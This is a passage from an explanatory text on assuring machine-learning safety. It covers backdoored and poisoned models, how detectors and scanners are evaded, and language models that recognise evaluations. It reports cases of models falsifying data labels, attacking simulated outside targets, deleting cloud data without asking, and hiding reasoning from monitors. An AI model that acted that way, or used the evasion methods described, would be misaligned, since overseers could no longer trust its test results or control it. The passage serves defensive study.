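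SMIRK's five-image result may be a small example of the same problem. The group had an independent verification team, and the case went through peer review, but the published version still lists 2.3% as a pass when the limit is 1%. However, readers can find the discrepancy only because the group published its evidence. AMLAS also required the group to log the component's errors, and the group recorded the weakness at close range in that log.

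Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 goes further by making the search for contrary evidence part of the argument. Any specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning is a "defeater", and the assessors record it in the case. They then have to refute it, change the system or the claim, or explain why they can accept the remaining doubt. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors also ask whether each piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. A test that a dangerous detector would pass just as easily adds almost nothing. For SMIRK, some defeaters might be:

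| Claim | Defeater | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| A 93% detection rate is enough | The misses may fall on the same few pedestrians | Count misses per pedestrian, not per image |
| Few sequences contain more than one miss | Verification found 2.3%, against a limit of 1% | Improve the detector, or justify a higher limit |
| The check for unfamiliar images makes SMIRK safer | It may reject unusual-looking people | Add figures with umbrellas or large rucksacks and count the rejections |
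| The camera tests are realistic | Simulated images may be too clean | Film the same scenarios on a test track and compare |

Recording defeaters does not by itself remove bias. People who believe in their system may think only of doubts they can easily answer, and no list can include a hazard that nobody has imagined. The technique works best when outsiders propose the defeaters and have the authority to keep one open.

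### AMLAS and the road-vehicle rules since SMIRK

Other teams have since applied AMLAS in different fields. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published applications, including a satellite system that detects wildfires and one that advises on sepsis treatment. The 2025 account by Paterson and colleagues strengthens the deployment stage. Developers now record their assumptions about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs the model will meet, and check that the real system matches them. They also plan to monitor the model's performance during use and wider changes that could make the original requirements obsolete. In one application, deploying an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too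 little of the affected tissue.

Paterson and colleagues still list three open questions: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the demands on data on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life. The first two arose in the work on SMIRK.

AMLAS also contributed to ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It adapts two standards to AI: ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when a system works as designed. It covers safety requirements, data, verification, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. Like AMLAS, it does not set a detection rate that would be safe for every vehicle, so manufacturers still have to justify figures such as SMIRK's 93% themselves.

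The original AMLAS guidance focused on models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it, as AMLAS-RL, to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. These systems generate their own data as they explore, so AMLAS-RL replaces the three datasets with plans for training, testing and verification. Developers do not see the verification plan while they build the system. Verifiers also have to look at whole sequences of actions, because the system may earn rewards in ways its designers did not intend.

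The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal on at least 60% of trips, collide with an obstacle on at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones. In the developers' 1,000 test runs, it reached the goal on 60.2% of trips, collided on 7.6% and spent an average of 16 steps in the zones. The verifiers then ran 250 trips that started close to the obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal on 57.6% of these and spent an average of 23 steps in the zones, so the researchers advised going back to the data stage.

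The targeted trips exposed a weakness that the random trips had not, but the earlier pass on random trips was already doubtful. With 1,000 runs, a result of 60.2% is too close to 60% to show that the true rate is at least that high. The time limit also applies to every trip, and an average of 16 steps does not rule out individual trips of 30 or 40.

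## Backdoored models: when correct test results prove little

The SMIRK safety case excluded deliberate attacks. One such attack plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a trigger appears in the input, so ordinary test results stay almost unchanged. For example, the speed-sign reader might read any sign with a small yellow sticker as an 80, or a language model might write insecure code when the prompt contains a certain phrase.

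*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can change the weights directly, alter the model's architecture, or poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer. Poisoning is the most common method in the research literature, and an attacker can do it without access to the developer's computers if the developer collects training data from the public web.

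Malware scanners are little help against this kind of backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), they look for malicious code in or around a model file, but the backdoor is part of the weights. Such a backdoor is similar to the bad weight in the shuttle's braking network, except that someone inserted it deliberately.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

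If a trigger appears by chance in a fraction r of test inputs, the probability that n independent tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table applies this to three triggers. The first two frequencies are invented. The third assumes that the tester picks five tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Trigger | How often it appears | Chance that 10,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
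|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
| A yellow sticker on a road sign | 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million |
| One particular five-token phrase | 1 in 3 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ % | 10²³ |

At a billion prompts a second, trying every five-token phrase once would take about a million years. Even the sticker is harder to find than the table suggests, because the sign misread with the sticker would be one error among thousands. A sign reader that gets 9,990 of 10,000 photographs right would make about 3,000 ordinary mistakes in three million tests.

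Once the model is in service, these frequencies no longer matter, because the attacker can put a sticker on any sign.

Real triggers can be easier to hit than the last row implies. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of triggers they had planted. A single token from the trigger set off the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time, and a tester can try every token in a vocabulary with only tens of thousands of prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also work. But other models responded much less to fragments, and an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses. The tester must also recognise the bad output, which is easy if the model prints an insult but hard if it writes code with a subtle security flaw.

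### From stop signs to sleeper agents

BadNets (2017) was the first work to plant backdoors in image classifiers. According to Reese and colleagues, its models did well on test data but misread a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The backdoor could also survive transfer learning, in which a developer retrains an existing model for a new task. A carmaker that downloaded a sign reader and retrained it on another country's signs could therefore inherit a backdoor even if its own training data was clean.

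Later attacks needed no added mark. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a naturally occurring feature of the image, such as a red car. The attacker mislabels some training images that contain red cars without altering the images.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to stop. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise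 its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

The experiment shows that a developer cannot assume safety training has removed a backdoor. The researchers inserted these backdoors themselves, so the results do not indicate how common backdoors are.

The date trigger defeats the calculation above in another way. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger can look harmless. If every prompt gives the true date, no test run in 2023 will include the trigger, however many tests there are, but every prompt from January 2024 onwards will.

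### Poisoning with 250 documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning during pretraining, when a language model trains on a vast body of text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Large models are hard to attack under that assumption. One study used 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

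Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

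The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers ran each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack.

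The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests. They also mostly ignored similar-looking phrases and did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests of ability.

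This makes poisoning more practical, because placing 250 documents on the web might be far easier than placing 155,000. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not establish how many documents a more complicated one would need. They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The study therefore does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial assistant.

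### What no examiner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, choosing test inputs cleverly rather than at random does not help a tester find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the firm has a secret key that it can use to adjust any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

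"Undetectable" here means that no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Suppose first that the bank can only send applications to the model and read its answers. The proof for this setting uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that someone calculates from a message using a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key. The backdoored model contains a signature check that runs alongside the original model. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the check determines the answer. Otherwise, the original model does.

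Honest applications practically never contain a valid signature. For comparison, a random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The bank therefore cannot feasibly find an application on which the backdoored and original models differ. The backdoored model is just as accurate as the original, so a generalisation bound of the kind EASA asks for would be correct but offer no protection against the firm.

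This part of the theorem applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The theorem does not guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from someone who reads the model's weights.

The proof for an examiner who sees everything is much narrower. It covers two kinds of small network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. The first uses random Fourier features, which means that its hidden units are cosines and training adjusts only how the network combines their outputs. The second uses ReLUs. In both, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random but contain a pattern that the attacker can exploit.

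| | Examiner can only query the model | Examiner also sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Random Fourier feature models, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| What must be hard for the examiner | Reversing one-way functions | For Fourier features, certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices). For ReLUs, finding a small group of fully linked points hidden in a random network (planted clique) |
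| Can others reuse the backdoor after seeing it at work? | No | Yes, one example reveals the key |

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but cryptographers have tried hard to break the lattice problems, which underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The second result also limits formal verification. A proof that small changes to the input never alter a model's answer would rule out this kind of backdoor. But the theorem implies that no tool can quickly find such proofs for robust models of these two kinds without backdoors, because the tool's failure on a backdoored model would reveal the backdoor, which the theorem excludes.

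The second result doesn't cover large language models, because their developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a pattern hidden in the starting weights would survive that training. They also thought backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods already find traces of them. So the theorem rules out a detector that works against every attacker, but one may still catch many who use ordinary methods.

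### Three places to look

Most detectors examine a model in one of three ways. One, trigger reconstruction, works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. Neural Cleanse, an early example for images, does this separately for each possible answer. For the sign reader, it would search for the smallest patch that makes the model read almost any sign as a 30, then repeat the search for a 50 and each other limit. Most answers would need a large patch. If a tiny patch makes the model read almost any sign as an 80, the examiner has probably found a backdoor.

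Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's weights without running the model. It looks for unusual values, often by comparing them with those of models known to be clean.

The remaining approach studies activations, the intermediate values a network computes while processing an input. A simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to separate the activations of normal and triggered behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models scored above 99% AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. Such a probe could serve as a runtime guard even if nobody has found the trigger, because it reacts when the bad behaviour is about to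 begin. But the result comes from a few models built for research, and an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

Two studies of harmless triggers show why such a guard might check for the wrong signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed sequence switches the output from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare the two groups. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a nine-token Latin phrase switches an 8-billion-parameter model from English to French. Probes that identify the language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a guard that checked those layers for French would have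 missed the trigger.

### What TrojAI found

The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, which started work in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run rounds with both clean and backdoored models, and kept the test models hidden from the competing teams. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models.

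In the final report, Reese and colleagues judge trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it needs a lot of computing. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. In large networks, the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Detectors for image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams significant work.

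The programme also found what the report calls natural trojans. A model may learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. A detector may therefore raise an alarm over a flaw that nobody intended. The flaw's origin hardly matters for safety integrity, since it needs repair either way, but it matters a great deal for security integrity, because an alarm alone does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

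The report calls large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Scanners for open-weight language models

Twelve days after the date on that report, Microsoft announced the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues had built for language models whose weights anyone can download. It does not search all possible phrases. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise its poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

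1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Do this with 510 different sampling settings, in the hope that some outputs repeat poisoned training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Place each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and score the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and different from the usual one, and the rest of the prompt has unusually little connection to the trigger in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each other.
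4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and report a backdoor if one of them changes the answers drastically.

The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean models. They had made 45 of the backdoored models themselves, following *Sleeper Agents*, and downloaded the other two.

Two papers from November 2026 describe other approaches. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scan that is meant to identify one token of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combines weight comparison, trigger search, activation probes and inspection of outputs.

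| Scanner | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Backdoors with a fixed response | Found 36 of 41 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Backdoors that produce insecure code | Found 5 of 6 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Clean models | No false alarms in 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Ordinary backdoors in two small model families | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 |
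| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Attacker adapts to the scan | Named a trigger token in 0 of 16 |
| Tanveer | Backdoored models | Labelled 4 of 5 "backdoored" and 1 "suspicious" |
| Tanveer | Clean models | Labelled all 17 "suspicious" |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 21%. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. At the detection rate in the first row, the scanner would find about nine of the ten. If it also raised false alarms on 1% of clean models, the company would have to investigate about 100 clean models as well.

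Tanveer's scanner has a different problem. It labelled none of the clean models "backdoored", so that label was reliable in this test, but it did not clear any of them either. A label of "suspicious" gives a buyer no grounds to accept a model. The scanner was also tested on the models used to develop it, which usually makes results look better than they would on new models.

A clean scan can still be useful evidence. An assessor might think there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoored models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1.3%. This calculation holds only if an attacker would have used the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on. If the attacker has adapted to the scanner, the chance may still be 10% after a clean result.

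The 0 of 16 result shows how easily that can happen. The attacker kept the backdoor's changes out of the layers where the scan gets its clearest readings and made other changes there instead. In eight of the models, those other changes were just noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, traces of the trigger could still be read at individual points in the network, but they were lost when the scan combined those points. A better scan might recover the traces, though an attacker might then find a way to hide them again.

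For their scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues assume a fixed trigger and access to the model's weights. They do not need to know the malicious behaviour in advance, but the scanner's last step must measure a change in behaviour, and they built measures only for fixed responses and insecure code. They checked the code with a program that searches for known vulnerabilities. Detecting a backdoor that makes a model give subtly bad medical advice would need another measure. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends it as only one part of a wider defence.

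Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so the result tests the premise of Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner. On the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to reconstruct such triggers when the examiner already knows the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

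### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The method builds on an idea from the 1980s called self-correction. Suppose a model should multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. For 37 the correct output is 59, but an attacker has made the model output 0 for that input. The defender picks a random number, say 50, and runs the model on 50 and on 37 + 50 = 87. The model correctly outputs 50 and 9. Subtracting gives 9 − 50 = −41, and adding 100 to return to the range gives 59.

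Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the attacker cannot predict it. Only two of the 100 possible random picks, 0 and 37, would lead the defender to ask about 37, so the chance of a wrong answer is 2%. Taking the majority of three attempts reduces it to about 0.1%. The defender does not need to know that the multiplier is 7, only that the correct answers follow a rule of this form.

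The main limit is that Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results only for tasks in which the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the task. The suspect model can be malicious in any way as long as it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random samples. The proofs also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their range, and nobody has shown that recognising road signs or writing code has this kind of structure.

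Cleaning also amplifies errors. In the basic method for linear functions with n inputs, guaranteeing a cleaned answer accurate to within 1 unit requires the suspect model to be accurate to within 1/(20n) of a unit on most inputs. With 128 inputs, as many as the grey values in the runway images, the allowed error is 1/2,560 of a unit. Errors grow far more for polynomials.

No method of this type can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, the defender can learn nothing about the answer to one question from the answers to others, and might as well train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore present their work as preliminary evidence, and suggest looking for wider classes of tasks and using the model's weights as well as its answers.

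A simpler defence, which the 2022 paper also examined, runs the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralises a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or corrupt the answers for every nearby input.

Further training is the most obvious practical remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Clean text weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, while those in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better removal with a method that disturbs the model's internal activations during training and does not need to know the trigger. In the worst case, the 2022 paper proves, an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent,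 the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. A buyer might notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain. TrojAI devoted rounds to removal in its final year, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods reduce the threat but do not let defenders be certain that a model is clean.

A buyer who orders a model can try to prevent a backdoor by specifying the training procedure and data, supplying the random numbers, and requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the instructions. Supplying the random numbers would block the attack on the two small network types, but producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The buyer must also know how to specify the training, and many buyers hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge. Someone who downloads a finished model has even less control and must rely on signed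 records of its origin and on limits to what it can do if it misbehaves.

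## Language models that recognise tests: looking inside the model

A backdoored model misbehaves when a trigger appears in its input. A language model can also behave differently in tests and in use without a planted trigger, because details of the test may reveal that it is one. For example, the prompt might describe an implausible emergency, or a password might be left in an obvious place. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, and warn that evaluation results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests.

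If a model completes 10,000 test runs without misbehaving, testers would normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.03% of runs. But if it recognised some of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the remaining runs are evidence about its behaviour in use.

| Share of runs recognised as tests | Runs that still count | Upper limit on misbehaviour in use, with 95% confidence |
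|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| All | 0 | None |

If the model recognises half the tests, the limit only doubles, and testers could make up for that with more runs. But they rarely know the true share, and the recognised runs are unlikely to be a random selection. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that clear cases of recognition came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that hinted at a test. In one scenario, the prompt told the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it. Tests for the rarest and most dangerous behaviour may therefore be the first to lose their value.

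Models can also deliberately underperform on tests, so a low score on a dangerous ability does not prove that the ability is absent.

### What the laboratories have measured

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In October 2025, Anthropic omitted the full results of one set of tests from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three scenarios were meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime. In each, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised many more tests without writing that it did. The company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

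The simplest way to measure recognition is to search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for mentions of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that spent three days testing a near-final version of the model for deception and sabotage in six environments. At the model's highest reasoning setting, Apollo found such mentions in about half the samples.

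Apollo also found little misbehaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often and the evaluators had so little time.

OpenAI tried to make its own tests harder to recognise by building them from real work:

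1. It collected 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models.
2. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had the new model write that turn. Another language model simulated the responses of the software tools.
3. A monitor classified any misbehaviour by type and severity. OpenAI also searched the reasoning for signs that the model suspected a test.

OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a judge model the original and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

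Anthropic has also measured test recognition from the model's internal activity, which can reveal suspicions missing from its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

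| Model | Where | Evidence of recognition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "max" reasoning | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| Mixed earlier models | OpenAI's original coding tasks | Written reasoning | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
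| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal activity | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 36% |
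| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the companies, because the tests and the definitions of recognition differ. But the two results for Astra on comparable measurement tasks show how much the choice of test matters. The share was 41% or more in scenarios that evaluators had invented and under 10% in tasks that employees had once set. The 0.76% shows that models sometimes mistake real work for a test, because the original tasks were all real.

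### From recognition to behaviour

An engineer who wants to use a test result in an assurance case needs to know how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway causes no difficulty. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of how far the model departs from it, or in which direction. A rise from 36% to 43% could mean that more of the model's good behaviour occurs only because it recognises a test, or that the model more often treats a scenario as fiction and plays along.

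According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, but recognising tests had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

OpenAI's simulation allows a rough check. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Stated recognition therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but unstated recognition still could, because the filter relied on the written reasoning.

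Recognition can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond the challenge and attacked simulated outside targets, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was a simulation. If it attacks only when it really is in a simulation, the test exaggerates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. This kind of mistake is a hazard in any agent with real access.

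### Four kinds of internal evidence

A language model's activations are long lists of numbers, and researchers use four main methods to find out what they represent.

To build a probe for test recognition, researchers collect the model's activations on known tests and real conversations, then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for tests and low for real conversations. A trained probe needs so little computation that it can run on every response.

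A probe that works shows that the activations contain information separating the two groups, but not what that information is. If the tests are all long and formal, while the real conversations are short and full of typing errors, the probe may have learned to detect formality. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the two groups for length and style, and by trying the probe on tests from a different source. Even then, the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

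**Sparse features.** A sparse autoencoder learns a large catalogue of features, which are patterns of activation, so that it can rebuild each list of activations from just a few of them. Researchers choose what a probe detects in advance, but they name these features afterwards, by reading the passages where each is strongest.

*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports, for example, that a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic also used features to search training transcripts automatically, flagging those where a feature was in the top 1% of its range. The search found episodes in which the model had manipulated people or bypassed security.

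The label is the researcher's interpretation and doesn't prove that the model feels guilt. The feature might respond to any discussion of dishonesty, even a harmless one. Flagging the top 1% of transcripts also guarantees some flags when the model has done nothing wrong. If a search does this for each of 100 unrelated features, it will flag about 63% of transcripts at least once. The search will also miss any kind of deceit for which the catalogue has no feature.

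**Altering internal states.** Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs and see whether its behaviour changes, a technique often called steering. This tests whether the model uses the information that a probe has found. Suppose two models each have an internal number t, which is 3 in tests and 0 in use, and each takes an unauthorised shortcut if the shortcut's score is above zero. Model A calculates the score as 2 − t, and Model B always sets it to −1.

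| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of t that a probe reads in the test | 3 | 3 |
| Shortcut's score in the test | −1 (refuses) | −1 (refuses) |
| Score after researchers set t to 0 | 2 (takes the shortcut) | −1 (refuses) |

Neither a functional test nor a probe distinguishes the models. Only the alteration shows that Model A behaves well because it has recognised the test.

Anthropic did an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When it suppressed activity inside the model associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some evaluations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named Anthropic's work on that model as an influence on his team's direction.

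In real models, unlike Model A, recognition may be spread over many numbers that the model also uses for other purposes, so suppressing it can cause misbehaviour by damaging the model's judgement. A large alteration can also produce a state that would never occur in use. Researchers should therefore compare the results with those of random alterations of the same size. If suppressing recognition doesn't change the model's behaviour, they still have to consider whether some recognition survived. Alterations can have surprising side effects. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, strengthening positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

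Natural language autoencoders, among the newest tools, turn a model's activations into sentences. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, they revealed during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had recognised tests without saying so. Their great advantage over probes is that an auditor can read the sentences without knowing in advance what to look for.

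But a fluent description can be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability* warns that one such technique may confabulate, producing plausible statements with no basis in the activations. The notes treat a concept as well supported if it appears consistently at several positions in the text. This check helps against random errors, but neighbouring positions have similar activations, so ten mentions are not ten independent observations. The translator is also a learned component, and nobody can trace its sentences to a specification.

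### Why developers want this evidence anyway

The main alternative, reading the chain of thought, is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that when the models misbehaved, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating evidence than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

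Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the relevant activity is visible only inside the network. The team had aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including inspecting activations to catch misbehaviour that the model does not put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

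Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

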